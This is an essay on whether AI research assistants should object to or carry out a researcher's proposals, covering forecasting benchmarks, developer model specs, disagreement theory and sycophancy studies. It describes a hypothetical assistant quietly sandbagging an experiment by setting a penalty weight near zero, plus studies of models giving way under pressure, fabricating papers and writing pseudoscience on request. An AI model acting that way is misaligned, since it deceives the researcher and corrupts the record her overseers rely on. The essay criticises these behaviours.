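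Smaller models can learn the skill too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. The best reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that wrote out its reasoning before answering reached 71.35%. For an assistant that has to explain its objections, a slightly less accurate verdict with reasons may be more useful than a verdict alone, provided that the stated reasons are the ones that produced it.

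Mule and colleagues chose pairs whose scores were roughly one, two or three standard deviations apart, which left out the pairs with the closest scores. The researcher with the loss term would be happy with half a point, so her question is much more like the comparisons they left out. An idea that loses to a rival may also still be better than what her team uses now.

### What the newest models can predict

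*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the autumn of 2026. Three models wrote 288 ideas for changing the code in eight small tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Half of the ideas were meant to improve the score, and the other half were meant to look reasonable but make it worse. The team ran every idea and asked five models to predict the new score from the old code, its score, the idea and the code change.

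Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78% and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. Two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, reached 72% and 69%. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting no improvement would have been right roughly 57% of the time. The models were worse at predicting the size of a change. Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results and were usually too small when the change was large.

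Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in results on a task classifying toxic comments, but only 39% on one identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on the size of a classifier's weights ten times as strong. It expected the change to hurt, and Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the change produced one of the larger improvements. Of the ideas that models intended to worsen the score, 15% of those from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved it, as did 27% of those from Kimi K3. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of these surprises may be noise.

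An assistant that predicts outcomes with 82% accuracy can still be wrong in most of its objections if the proposer's ideas usually work. Fable 5.1's attempts to improve the score succeeded 88% of the time. Suppose an assistant judges 1,000 ideas of that quality and correctly predicts 82% of the successes and 82% of the failures. It objects to 98 of the 120 ideas that would fail and 158 of the 880 that would work, so only 38% of its objections are right. Kimi K3's attempts succeeded 52% of the time, and for ideas of that quality, 81% of the same assistant's objections would be right. Bansal and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for successes and failures, so the 38% and 81% are only illustrations. But an assistant that knows a researcher's record should probably consider it before objecting.

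Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found that searching the literature did not measurably improve models' forecasts of experimental results. Six models each read seven recent papers, proposed small experiments, and gave the probability that each result would pass a threshold the model had set. Other agents ran nearly all of the 415 experiments, and 37% passed. Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used only the overall pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well without searching, after reading only the original paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, so a long search is not in itself a reason to trust an assistant's prediction.

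A forecaster is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The models in Kanke's study were miscalibrated in different directions. Some, including GPT-6 Astra, overestimated the chance that their experiments would pass, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 underestimated it. If the same tendencies carried over to people's proposals, Astra would miss more objections and the two Claude models would raise more wrong ones, so the same correction wouldn't suit every model.

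In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for an algorithm's score before testing it. Depending on the set-up, the result fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, and most misses were below it. The agents did not become better calibrated as a run went on, although they could see their earlier predictions, so giving an assistant a log of its past mistakes may not be enough to improve its calibration.

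The figures of about 50% for o3 and 82% for Opus 5.5 come from different tasks with different scoring, so they don't establish a trend. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide a better comparison in *TasteVal*, where they asked models of different ages to predict the scores of the same 1,173 experiments. The models could see earlier results from the same project. Prediction errors have fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, and the best models' errors are now about halfway between those of a naive forecast that repeats the last score and the minimum set by random noise in training. SoundnessBench included no model newer than the GPT-5.4 generation, so the latest models may well be better at spotting unsound plans than the ones it included.

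### Forecasting whether published findings replicate

An assistant may also doubt a proposal because it builds on a finding it doesn't trust. SCORE, the replication programme described earlier, tested how well people and machines can predict which findings will hold up. One group of people traded bets on replications in a market, and another discussed the claims in small groups before giving probabilities. The Center for Open Science reports that their best-performing methods were right 76% and 78% of the time.

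Those figures are the top ends of the ranges. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives median accuracies of 73% for the market and 68% for the discussion groups, across different ways of combining the forecasts. The two projects forecast 3,000 papers, but only 37 replications were available to check them against. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, both methods had the same chance, about 76%, of having rated the replicated claim higher.

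SCORE's three automated systems did much worse. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, their output had roughly the same distribution as human judgments but failed to distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. Their developers designed them to predict experts' judgments, and a system can learn how sceptical experts usually are without learning which findings are unlikely to replicate.

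Newer systems have improved, though not steadily. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition for automated forecasts of whether research claims would replicate. No team in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, which a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which covered 41 claims about health behaviour. In the third round, 61% of the claims the systems rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. The systems could to some extent distinguish claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't, but they were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, possibly because the replication rate had been higher in earlier rounds.

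### Experts and automated judges often disagree

Experiments are expensive, so many studies compare an AI's verdict with an expert's opinion instead of an experimental result. The largest is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted the central puzzle from each of thousands of recent preprints and had 26 models propose hypotheses. Then 6,749 of the preprints' authors, from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them.

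Three AI judges then rated ideas with the same instructions. Their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, even when the prompt encouraged extreme scores. Such ratings give a researcher little help in deciding which ideas to drop.

Weak agreement doesn't prove the AI judges were wrong, because the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and rated them as more likely to be true. The judges were also older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the average rating of two experts on 50 research proposals, while the two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an average of two ratings is less noisy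 than one. A third expert who had a correlation of 0.56 with each of the first two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, slightly higher than the AI judges had.

More recent models still had trouble with a harder set of proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The researchers also often disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs, and 68% afterwards among the judgments they felt strongly about.

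### Where false refutations come from

The tests above mostly measure how well a model judges an idea when it has a fair description of the evidence. An assistant can also have the evidence wrong to begin with. It may believe in a failure that never happened, or misunderstand what a real failure showed.

Part of the problem is the literature that models learn from. Researchers publish positive results far more readily than null ones, and Bao and colleagues argue that this is why models so rarely suggest that two things might be unrelated. People seldom propose such null hypotheses spontaneously, and no model in their study did. In medicine and social science, the share of papers whose abstracts report a null result had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the fall to AI use, though the timing alone can't establish the cause.

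Missing null results mainly make an assistant too optimistic, because it never reads about the failures. But a biased literature can also make it too pessimistic. If a proposal contradicts a published finding, the assistant may treat the finding as a refutation, even though only about half of the papers in SCORE's replications held up. Papers that introduce a new method also tend to describe its rivals briefly and sometimes unfairly, as Wen and colleagues noticed when they collected their pairs. When such a paper says that a rival method "performs poorly", the only evidence may be a hurried test by researchers who wanted their own method to do better.

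Careless reading leads to more false refutations. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 38.8% when it received only the abstracts of related papers, but rose to 53.0% when it received summaries of the full texts. With only the abstracts, it tended to favour older ideas. That bias would hurt a new proposal even if the literature contained no evidence against it.

Summaries can also be wrong. When Mule and colleagues checked their AI-written descriptions of methods against the papers, about 8% contained errors, and a few described a method the paper didn't use. In Wen and colleagues' data, the most common mistake was reading a score backwards, for instance by treating a higher value as better when lower is better. This can make a success look like a failure, which the assistant may then cite with complete confidence.

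An experiment log can mislead even when every number in it is right. In Kanke's study, four groups of agents tested nearly the same hypothesis, and three AI reviewers agreed that all four results supported it. Three groups had set their threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed. An assistant that searched only for pass or fail outcomes would count the fourth result as evidence against the hypothesis.

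The assistant may have produced the misleading failure itself. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than the best human expert on each task, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An assistant that rarely repeats experiments will record some good ideas as failures after a single unlucky run.

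Finally, a model that doesn't know whether an idea has failed may guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests for guessing with AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Ordinary tests score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing, but AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly.

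When the firm introduced the test, all but three of the models it had tried were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. The rate can change a lot from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum effort setting and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate is a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so 51% does not mean that 51% of its answers are wrong.

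The researcher's assistant can cite a log entry, so it has little reason to guess. The risk of guessing is greater when a search finds nothing and she asks whether anyone has tried the idea before. A model that tends to guess may then invent a plausible paper with a negative result, and she could abandon her penalty because of an experiment that nobody ran.

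## When should the assistant object, and when should it do as asked?

An assistant that is often wrong about which ideas will fail shouldn't treat its judgment as final, but it should still share that judgment because the researcher would want to know about the earlier run. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how they want their models to behave, and both are relevant to whether the assistant should object or do as asked.

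### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, gives the example of a person who wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may "voice its concerns but should nonetheless respect the wishes of the user" and attempt the fix their way. More generally, Claude may do as asked while saying that it disagrees, but it may not give deliberately vague answers to avoid an argument.

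If Claude helps, Askell and colleagues want it either to do its best or to make clear where it is holding back. They rule out "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse work while implying that it is the model's best. Claude may also refuse, and doesn't always have to explain why, but it must be open about refusing.

These provisions settle part of the researcher's case. Claude should volunteer information a person would want unless there is a stronger reason not to. The example contains no such reason, so the assistant should tell her about the log entry. A model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but doesn't have to fix them. The missing comparison run is a similar problem, so the assistant should mention it and let her decide.

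OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), compares the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything. The model may "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or with the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else. It also explains why OpenAI's models follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them.

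OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version groups its guidance around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means helping people understand their situation and make their own choices.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from OpenAI saying that the model may raise consequences a person has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". Under this passage, an assistant shouldn't leave the researcher's penalty out of the run because it thinks she would drop it if she had read the log. Mowshowitz complains, though, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't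 teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The penalty is a difficult case because the evidence against it is weak and the assistant doesn't know whether she wants to test the idea or just use it.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also requires the model to stay within a scope that the user has agreed to, including how much time and money it may spend, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. So the assistant can propose the small test or the full experiment, but it can't launch either on the team's machines unless the researcher has approved that kind of spending. OpenAI also warns that a model that asks for confirmation of trivial steps may teach people to approve everything without reading it, and the same could happen with objections.

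Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so experiments are needed to find out whether current models maintain a justified objection under pressure.

### Reasons to do as asked

The researcher is responsible for the project. If the penalty spoils the morning run, she will have to explain it to her team, while the assistant loses nothing. That is a reason to let her choose which risks to take, even when the assistant is better at predicting the results.

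She may also have evidence that the assistant hasn't seen, since people rarely give all their reasons when they ask for a code change. Suppose that last week she read 200 questions on which the full-size model gave different answers to two wordings, and in most of them one of the two answers was right. This would suggest that the model often has the knowledge but fails to use it, so making it more consistent might help.

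She can also learn from a failed run. If disagreement falls and accuracy doesn't move, she learns that inconsistency wasn't what limited the model's accuracy, which she couldn't learn from the two scores in the log. Researchers also develop their judgment partly by trying ideas that don't work, although she may be able to learn the same lesson from a small run for less money.

The remaining reason is that a whole field can wrongly treat an idea as refuted. In 1954 the physician E. D. Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But the stain Palmer used shows the relevant bacterium poorly, and its role was not established until the 1980s, by Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who later received a Nobel Prize for the work. An assistant in 1970 would have found a large, carefully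 reported negative result and might well have advised a young doctor against pursuing the idea.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman discusses this case in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He simulated communities of scientists who choose between two theories, test the one they favour and share their results. Communities settled on the worse theory more often when everyone saw everyone else's results, because a few unlucky early results could make everyone abandon the better one at once. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that this happens only under some conditions, mainly when the theories are hard to tell apart. Small improvements to a language model are often hard to tell apart, so the worry may apply to the loss term.

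Assistants could make the problem worse because many teams use the same model. Suppose that 50 teams independently think of an idea, and each asks a different colleague who talks them out of it 90% of the time. The chance that at least one team tries it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If all 50 instead ask one model that gives everyone the same advice and advises against such ideas 90% of the time, that chance could be as low as 10%. Askell and colleagues have a similar concern. They want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people, and they suggest that it treat its responses as policies by imagining 1,000 users sending the same message.

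Some evidence suggests that AI systems already favour a narrower range of ideas than people do. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. They combined five agent designs with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. The prompts called for novelty, and those in one design included an instruction to produce ideas "unlike anything seen before".

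To compare the ideas, Tang and Yang converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, which is 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers the agents had started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those papers. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research keywords, while the later human papers covered 36.5%.

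The comparison probably makes people look somewhat more adventurous than they are. Papers often cite work outside their own topic, so a later paper may be far from the starting papers because it is about something else. A lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the result. Four of the five language models were fairly small, but the largest difference in breadth was for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study. Switching between models helped only a little, because ideas from different models were also closer together than human papers were.

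Tang and Yang studied the ideas that agents propose rather than the ones they object to. But if the pattern they found holds in ordinary use, much of the variety in research has to come from people, and an assistant that talks people out of unusual proposals reduces that variety.

### When other people bear the cost

The researcher has less of a claim to decide alone when a mistake would also hurt others. Her team shares the machines, so if the penalty wastes a slot, the colleague next in the queue loses out too. The assistant should tell her so and suggest that she check with whoever controls the schedule, but it shouldn't contact that person itself. In an example from OpenAI, a user is having trouble with a colleague, and the model may offer advice but must not contact the colleague on its own.

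Harm to people outside the team is a stronger reason to object. Aprotinin is a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Fergusson and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized controlled trials of aprotinin in cardiac surgery*, found 64 trials of it published between 1987 and 2002. The first 12 had already shown clearly that patients who received it needed fewer transfusions. Researchers nevertheless ran dozens more, in which many patients got a placebo, and the typical report cited only a fifth of the earlier trials. An assistant that had read them all should have objected before the next team recruited anybody. (A later trial linked the drug to more deaths than its alternatives, so the early trials had settled the question about bleeding but not the question of whether to use it.)

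Irreversible steps also call for more caution. The team can easily delete the penalty from its code, but it can't recover the last of a tissue sample. In machine learning, a set of unused test questions can be used up in a similar way, because it no longer gives a fair measure once a team has adjusted its model to do well on it. Askell and colleagues say Claude should weigh how reversible a harm is, along with how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. They also hold a model to a higher standard for actions nobody asked for, so an assistant that launches an expensive experiment to prove its point is more at fault than one that runs the same experiment on request.

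A user can relax some of this caution. Mowshowitz notes, with regret, that the October 2026 Model Spec moved the rule on limiting side effects from the highest level of authority, which users can't override, to a level they can override.

### Three theories of disagreement

The assistant may have told the researcher what it knows and still disagree with her about whether the penalty will work. Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. The assistant and the researcher aren't peers in this sense, but the theories still help show how each should respond to the other's opinion.

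Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two friends watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If they think their eyesight is equally good, each should have said before the race that, if they disagreed, they would have a 50% chance of being the one who was right. Finding out that they disagree gives neither of them a reason to raise that estimate. If one friend thinks the other has better eyesight, that friend's estimate should be lower.

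Averaging the two estimates is a crude way to apply this, and it works badly when each side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose both start with a 30% chance that the penalty works. The assistant knows only about the colleague's run, which had about 10% power. The researcher knows only about her 200 questions, and notes like hers are three times as likely if the penalty works as if it doesn't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule can combine them. The table also shows what would happen if the colleague's run had been a strong test of her proposal.

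| Power of the old run | Assistant's estimate | Researcher's estimate | Average of the two | Estimate from all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 56% | 43% | 55% |
| 95% | 2% | 56% | 29% | 6% |

Averaging gives the assistant's opinion far too much weight with the weak run and far too little with the strong one. The assistant and the human would do better to exchange their evidence before they compare conclusions.

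Elga's question is still useful for any remaining disagreement, because a team can answer it from its records. If experiments have settled 20 earlier disputes between the assistant and the researcher, and the assistant was right in 12, it should be about 60% confident that it is right in a new dispute of the same kind. This record will be biased, however, because it leaves out ideas the researcher gave up when the assistant objected.

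Thomas Kelly argued for a steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). On this view, someone who has judged the evidence correctly can keep their opinion when a person who has misjudged it disagrees, because the disagreement doesn't make their reasons any worse. This explains why an assistant shouldn't call the penalty promising after hearing only that the researcher has a good feeling about it. But it also means that an assistant that mistook the log entry for strong evidence was never entitled to its confidence, whether or not she disagreed.

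A person who has misjudged the evidence usually feels just as sure as one who hasn't, which is a problem for the steadfast view. An assistant that has read a score backwards will believe it has good reasons not to change its mind. Kelly later moderated his view and accepted that a capable person's disagreement is some evidence that one has made a mistake. That gives the assistant a reason to reread the log entry before repeating what it thinks the entry shows.

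Linda Zagzebski defends the most deferential view. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that if I have good reason to think someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, I should replace my own reasons with their belief instead of adding it to them. A patient, for example, doesn't average a doctor's diagnosis with their own guess. Jennifer Lackey objects that a patient who sets aside all their own reasons can't notice when the doctor has made an absurd mistake.

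In the example, the assistant knows the log and the literature better, while the researcher knows more about how this model fails and what the run is for. If she deferred completely, her estimate would fall from 56% to 29% and would no longer reflect her work on the 200 questions. If the assistant deferred completely to her, it would lose little here, but if the old run had been strong, it would be ignoring decisive evidence. Deference makes more sense on particular points. She can take the assistant's word for what the log contains, and it can take hers for what her notes contain.

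All three theories are about what to believe and leave open who should decide. A doctor may know better than a patient whether an operation will succeed, but the patient still chooses whether to have it. Similarly, the assistant can still think the penalty will probably fail while writing the code for it.

### A rule that depends on the stakes

A reasonable rule is for the assistant to state its objection once, with its best evidence, and ask what is different this time. After that, it should raise the objection again only if it has new evidence or the stakes have risen. Meanwhile, it should either do the work properly or decline openly.

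The best evidence is the old comparison together with its weaknesses. The assistant could give the colleague's two scores and add that they came from a single run, at one weight, of a much smaller model. It could then ask whether she expects the full-size model to behave differently, and point out that her plan has no comparison run. She can read this in under a minute, while a list of ten possible problems would take much longer and hide the one that matters most.

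If the assistant asks what is different, she can mention the 200 questions. Her answer also lets the assistant tell whether she has a reason or just a preference. If she says only that she wants to try it, the estimate doesn't change, but she is still free to go ahead.

What if she is asleep? Waiting for a reply is worthwhile only if

q × L > D

where q is the chance that her reply would rightly change the plan, L is the loss this would avoid and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose that a useless penalty wastes $2,000 of computing, a missed slot costs the team $5,000, and q is 20%. Waiting would then save $400 on average and cost $5,000, so the assistant should add the term and leave the objection at the top of its report. If the same run would overwrite the only copy of a dataset worth $300,000, waiting would save $60,000 on average, and the assistant should wait. It is no more certain of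 being right in the second case, but a mistake would cost far more.

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| The researcher loses a few hours of her own time if the idea fails | State the doubt in a line or two and start work |
| The team loses shared machine time | State the doubt before the run, suggest a cheaper version, and go ahead if she has the authority to decide |
| The step destroys data or uses up scarce material | Hold off until she has read the objection and confirmed |
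| The experiment would seriously harm people who haven't agreed to the risk | Decline openly |

Under this rule, the assistant should refuse only if it has some reason beyond thinking the idea won't work, such as harm to other people. Its forecasts aren't good enough to justify a refusal on their own, and the researcher could make the same change herself or ask another assistant.

The limit on reopening the dispute exists because repeating an objection adds no evidence and makes going ahead more tiresome for her, so she may give in just to make it stop. Rephrasing the argument doesn't add evidence either, and neither does agreement from another copy of the same model, which will probably make the same mistakes. But if the assistant checks the model early in the run and finds that the penalty isn't reducing disagreement at all, it should tell her at once. It should also speak up if she later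 wants to include the penalty in a run that costs 100 times as much, because a doubt too small to stop the cheaper run may be enough to stop that one.

The same standard should apply when the assistant withdraws an objection, and the researcher's annoyance isn't new evidence either. If they still disagree and the answer matters enough, an experiment will usually settle the question better than more discussion.

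The assistant should put as much effort into her idea as into one it believes in. It should choose a sensible weight for the penalty, check that the penalty reduces disagreement, and fix bugs carefully. Her colleague tried a single weight and stopped. A sceptical assistant could easily do the same, see no gain, and take this as proof that it was right.

### Why quietly changing the experiment is worse

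Suppose the assistant wants to protect the morning run without arguing. It adds the penalty as asked, but sets the weight so low that the term has almost no effect, and doesn't tell the researcher. The run goes well and the score is the same as usual. She concludes that the penalty doesn't help and writes "no gain, full-size model" in the log.

If she believes the run had 80% power, she will lower her estimate from 30% to about 8%, but it should stay at 30% because the experiment had no real chance of detecting the effect. The next person to search the log will find two failures, one of them on a full-size model, and the case against the penalty will look much stronger than it is. The assistant may later cite the false result to someone else.

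If the assistant had openly refused, she would have lost some time, but she would have known that nobody had tested the idea. If it had done as she asked, it might have wasted some computing time, but it would have produced a real result. The secret change takes as much computing time as complying and produces a false result that she has no reason to question.

A change that helps her idea does the same kind of damage. If the assistant secretly replaces her penalty with a better one and the score rises, she will credit the wrong method, and other teams that copy her description won't get the same gain. In both cases, the assistant should tell her. If it thinks a weight of 0.1 is too high, it can recommend 0.01, use whichever she chooses, and log it.

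Secret changes are also hard to detect, especially for a person with several agents running at once. If she discovers one, she will have to wonder which of the assistant's earlier results to trust, and checking them could take weeks. Sandbagging is therefore wrong even when the assistant is right that the idea would have failed.

### Why winning the argument proves little

People may give in to an assistant because it argues well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Neither task is much like a technical dispute with a researcher who can check the evidence, so the advantage may be smaller there. But a person who is busy or working outside their specialty often can't check much before deciding.

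Suppose the assistant is right in half of its disputes with the researcher. If it persuades her in 80% of the disputes where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong, then it is right in only 53% of the disputes it wins. A less persuasive assistant might win 60% of the disputes where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. It would win far fewer disputes, but it would be right in 75% of those it won. Her agreement is informative only to the extent that the assistant persuades her more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

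An assistant can produce a new argument every few seconds without tiring, while the researcher may need half an hour to check each one. A long exchange therefore favours the assistant whether or not it is right, which is another reason to object only once. The assistant can reduce this advantage by linking to the log entry so that she can read it herself, and by giving the best reason to think its objection is mistaken. Askell and colleagues similarly restrict Claude to legitimate ways of changing people's minds, such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments, and ask it to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

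If the assistant shows restraint, the researcher will sometimes ignore a correct objection that a more forceful assistant would have persuaded her to accept. When the stakes are too high to accept that risk, the assistant should look for better evidence or offer to run a test. If she drops the idea after hearing the objection, it should be logged as dropped without testing.

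## Do current models keep a justified objection under pressure?

An assistant that objects once and reopens the matter only for new evidence has to respond to reasons rather than to tone. Suppose the log had held fifty careful runs of the penalty, none of which showed any gain. The assistant might fail to mention them, mention them but give way when the researcher repeats that she believes in the idea, or stubbornly keep citing them after she has shown that one bug disabled the penalty in all of them. A test for only one of these failures can be misleading, because a model could pass a test for giving way by never changing its answer, or a test for stubbornness by always agreeing.

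Most measurements come from general conversations in which someone disputes a fact with a chatbot. Only a few studies gave models research tasks.

### Research agents that write up hopeless claims

*PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven research agents on 200 claims from Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for fringe science. Every claim was unfalsifiable or, like the idea of a perpetual motion machine, contradicted well-established principles. The selection excluded real scientific controversies. Each agent received a claim with supposed evidence for it, and was told to carry out a whole research project and write a paper supporting the claim. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the other six agents ran on GPT-5.4.

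| Agent | Refused outright | Wrote a report that rejected the claim | "Resistance" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 3.0% | 13.4% | 27.4 |
| EvoScientist | 0% | 3.5% | 26.9 |
| Nanobot | 0% | 4.0% | 21.5 |
| ResearchClaw | 0% | 1.5% | 20.3 |
| Codex | 0% | 7.0% | 19.4 |
| ARIS | 0% | 2.0% | 18.6 |
| Claude Code | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.4 |

The resistance score is 100 minus the average of a report's marks for quality, persuasiveness and faithfulness to the claim, so a badly formatted paper also raises it. OpenClaw scored 27.4 but refused or rejected about 16% of the claims, and the other agents did so less often. On average they finished a paper in between 3.5 and 14 minutes.

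Much of this happened because the prompt told the agents to support the claim. When Codex received a neutral prompt, the share of its reports that rejected the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%, and the quality of the papers stayed about the same. *PseudoBench* counts the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience. That is probably too harsh, because only the lowest mark for preserving the claim counted as a rejection, and some of the other reports may have weakened it. Still, Codex could evidently recognise many of these claims as hopeless and usually didn't say so unless the request left room for objections, and a researcher's request to "add this penalty" leaves little.

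The agents went along with claims that resembled physics, engineering or earth science more than with mystical or mathematical ones. A failed machine learning idea looks much more like real science than a perpetual motion machine does, so agents would presumably object to it even less often.

Models also leave errors uncorrected in everyday requests. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) compared how eight models handled a factual error when it stood alone and when it was part of a routine task. Within tasks, they left out the correction in 19.3% to 89.6% of cases, and four of the eight did so more than 80% of the time. Even a model that corrected 99.0% of the errors when they stood alone left 31.0% uncorrected within tasks, so knowing the facts did not guarantee a correction. Getting a reply without the correction took a median of one to four tries, depending on the model, so the rate for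 a single request may be lower.

A model may object so politely that people could miss the objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models in several languages often surrounded their disagreement with agreeable phrases. In a study with 300 people, the structure and wording of the pushback affected how well it corrected their beliefs. If the assistant opens with praise for the penalty and doesn't mention the log entry until its fourth sentence, a researcher with three other agents' messages to read may stop before reaching it.

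### Fifteen models and the climate

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study of AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference. In one experiment, they disputed answers that 15 models had got right. The pressure began with simple disagreement, then moved to claimed expertise and finally to fabricated evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Under this pressure, all 15 models abandoned some correct answers, and some denied that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change.

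*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, which does not mean that models reversed eight in ten of all their answers. Together, the two figures suggest that accuracy fell by roughly 25 to 28 points at the first objection and by a few more after that.

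Giving way to a fabricated study is not always sycophantic. A model that can't look the study up has to guess whether it exists, and real evidence should change its mind. But most of the changes came before the user had offered any evidence. (Since simple disagreement always came first, the experiment can't show that it is more persuasive than a claim to expertise. The least stable answers would have gone at the first push of any kind.)

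These were questions about established facts, not research tasks. In another part of the study, which was closer to research, the models judged whether a given finding counted for or against a scientific claim, and the best of them were right only 71% to 77% of the time. An assistant that misjudges evidence in this way can't reliably tell a good challenge from a bad one, however firmly it holds its position.

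### What a few conversations can show

Newer models mostly held firm in two informal tests. In TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the podcast host Mikah Sargent told GPT-6 three times that Canberra is not the capital of Australia, and three times that 51 is a prime number. It kept the correct answer every time. It was less steady on a made-up quarrel between two friends. It first blamed the one who had cancelled dinner, and after two objections that added no facts, it still blamed him, "though only slightly".

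Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, applied UNESCO's three kinds of pressure in 27 conversations about false climate claims, nine with each of three chatbots. No chatbot gave way at the user's first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free, signed-out version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations. In four of those five, the user had just said they were a climate scientist.

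Five failures in nine conversations prove that a product can fail in this way, but not how often it does. The result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. A model that gives way a quarter of the time would still hold firm in all nine conversations about 8% of the time. These conversations also covered only three claims, so they provide less information than nine independent ones would.

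The tests also don't show that models have improved since UNESCO's study. Illingworth points out that the study names only two of its 15 models and gives no results by model for this experiment, so the tests' results can't be compared with it. Both informal tests also used short exchanges about famous facts, while the researcher's dispute has no answer to look up.

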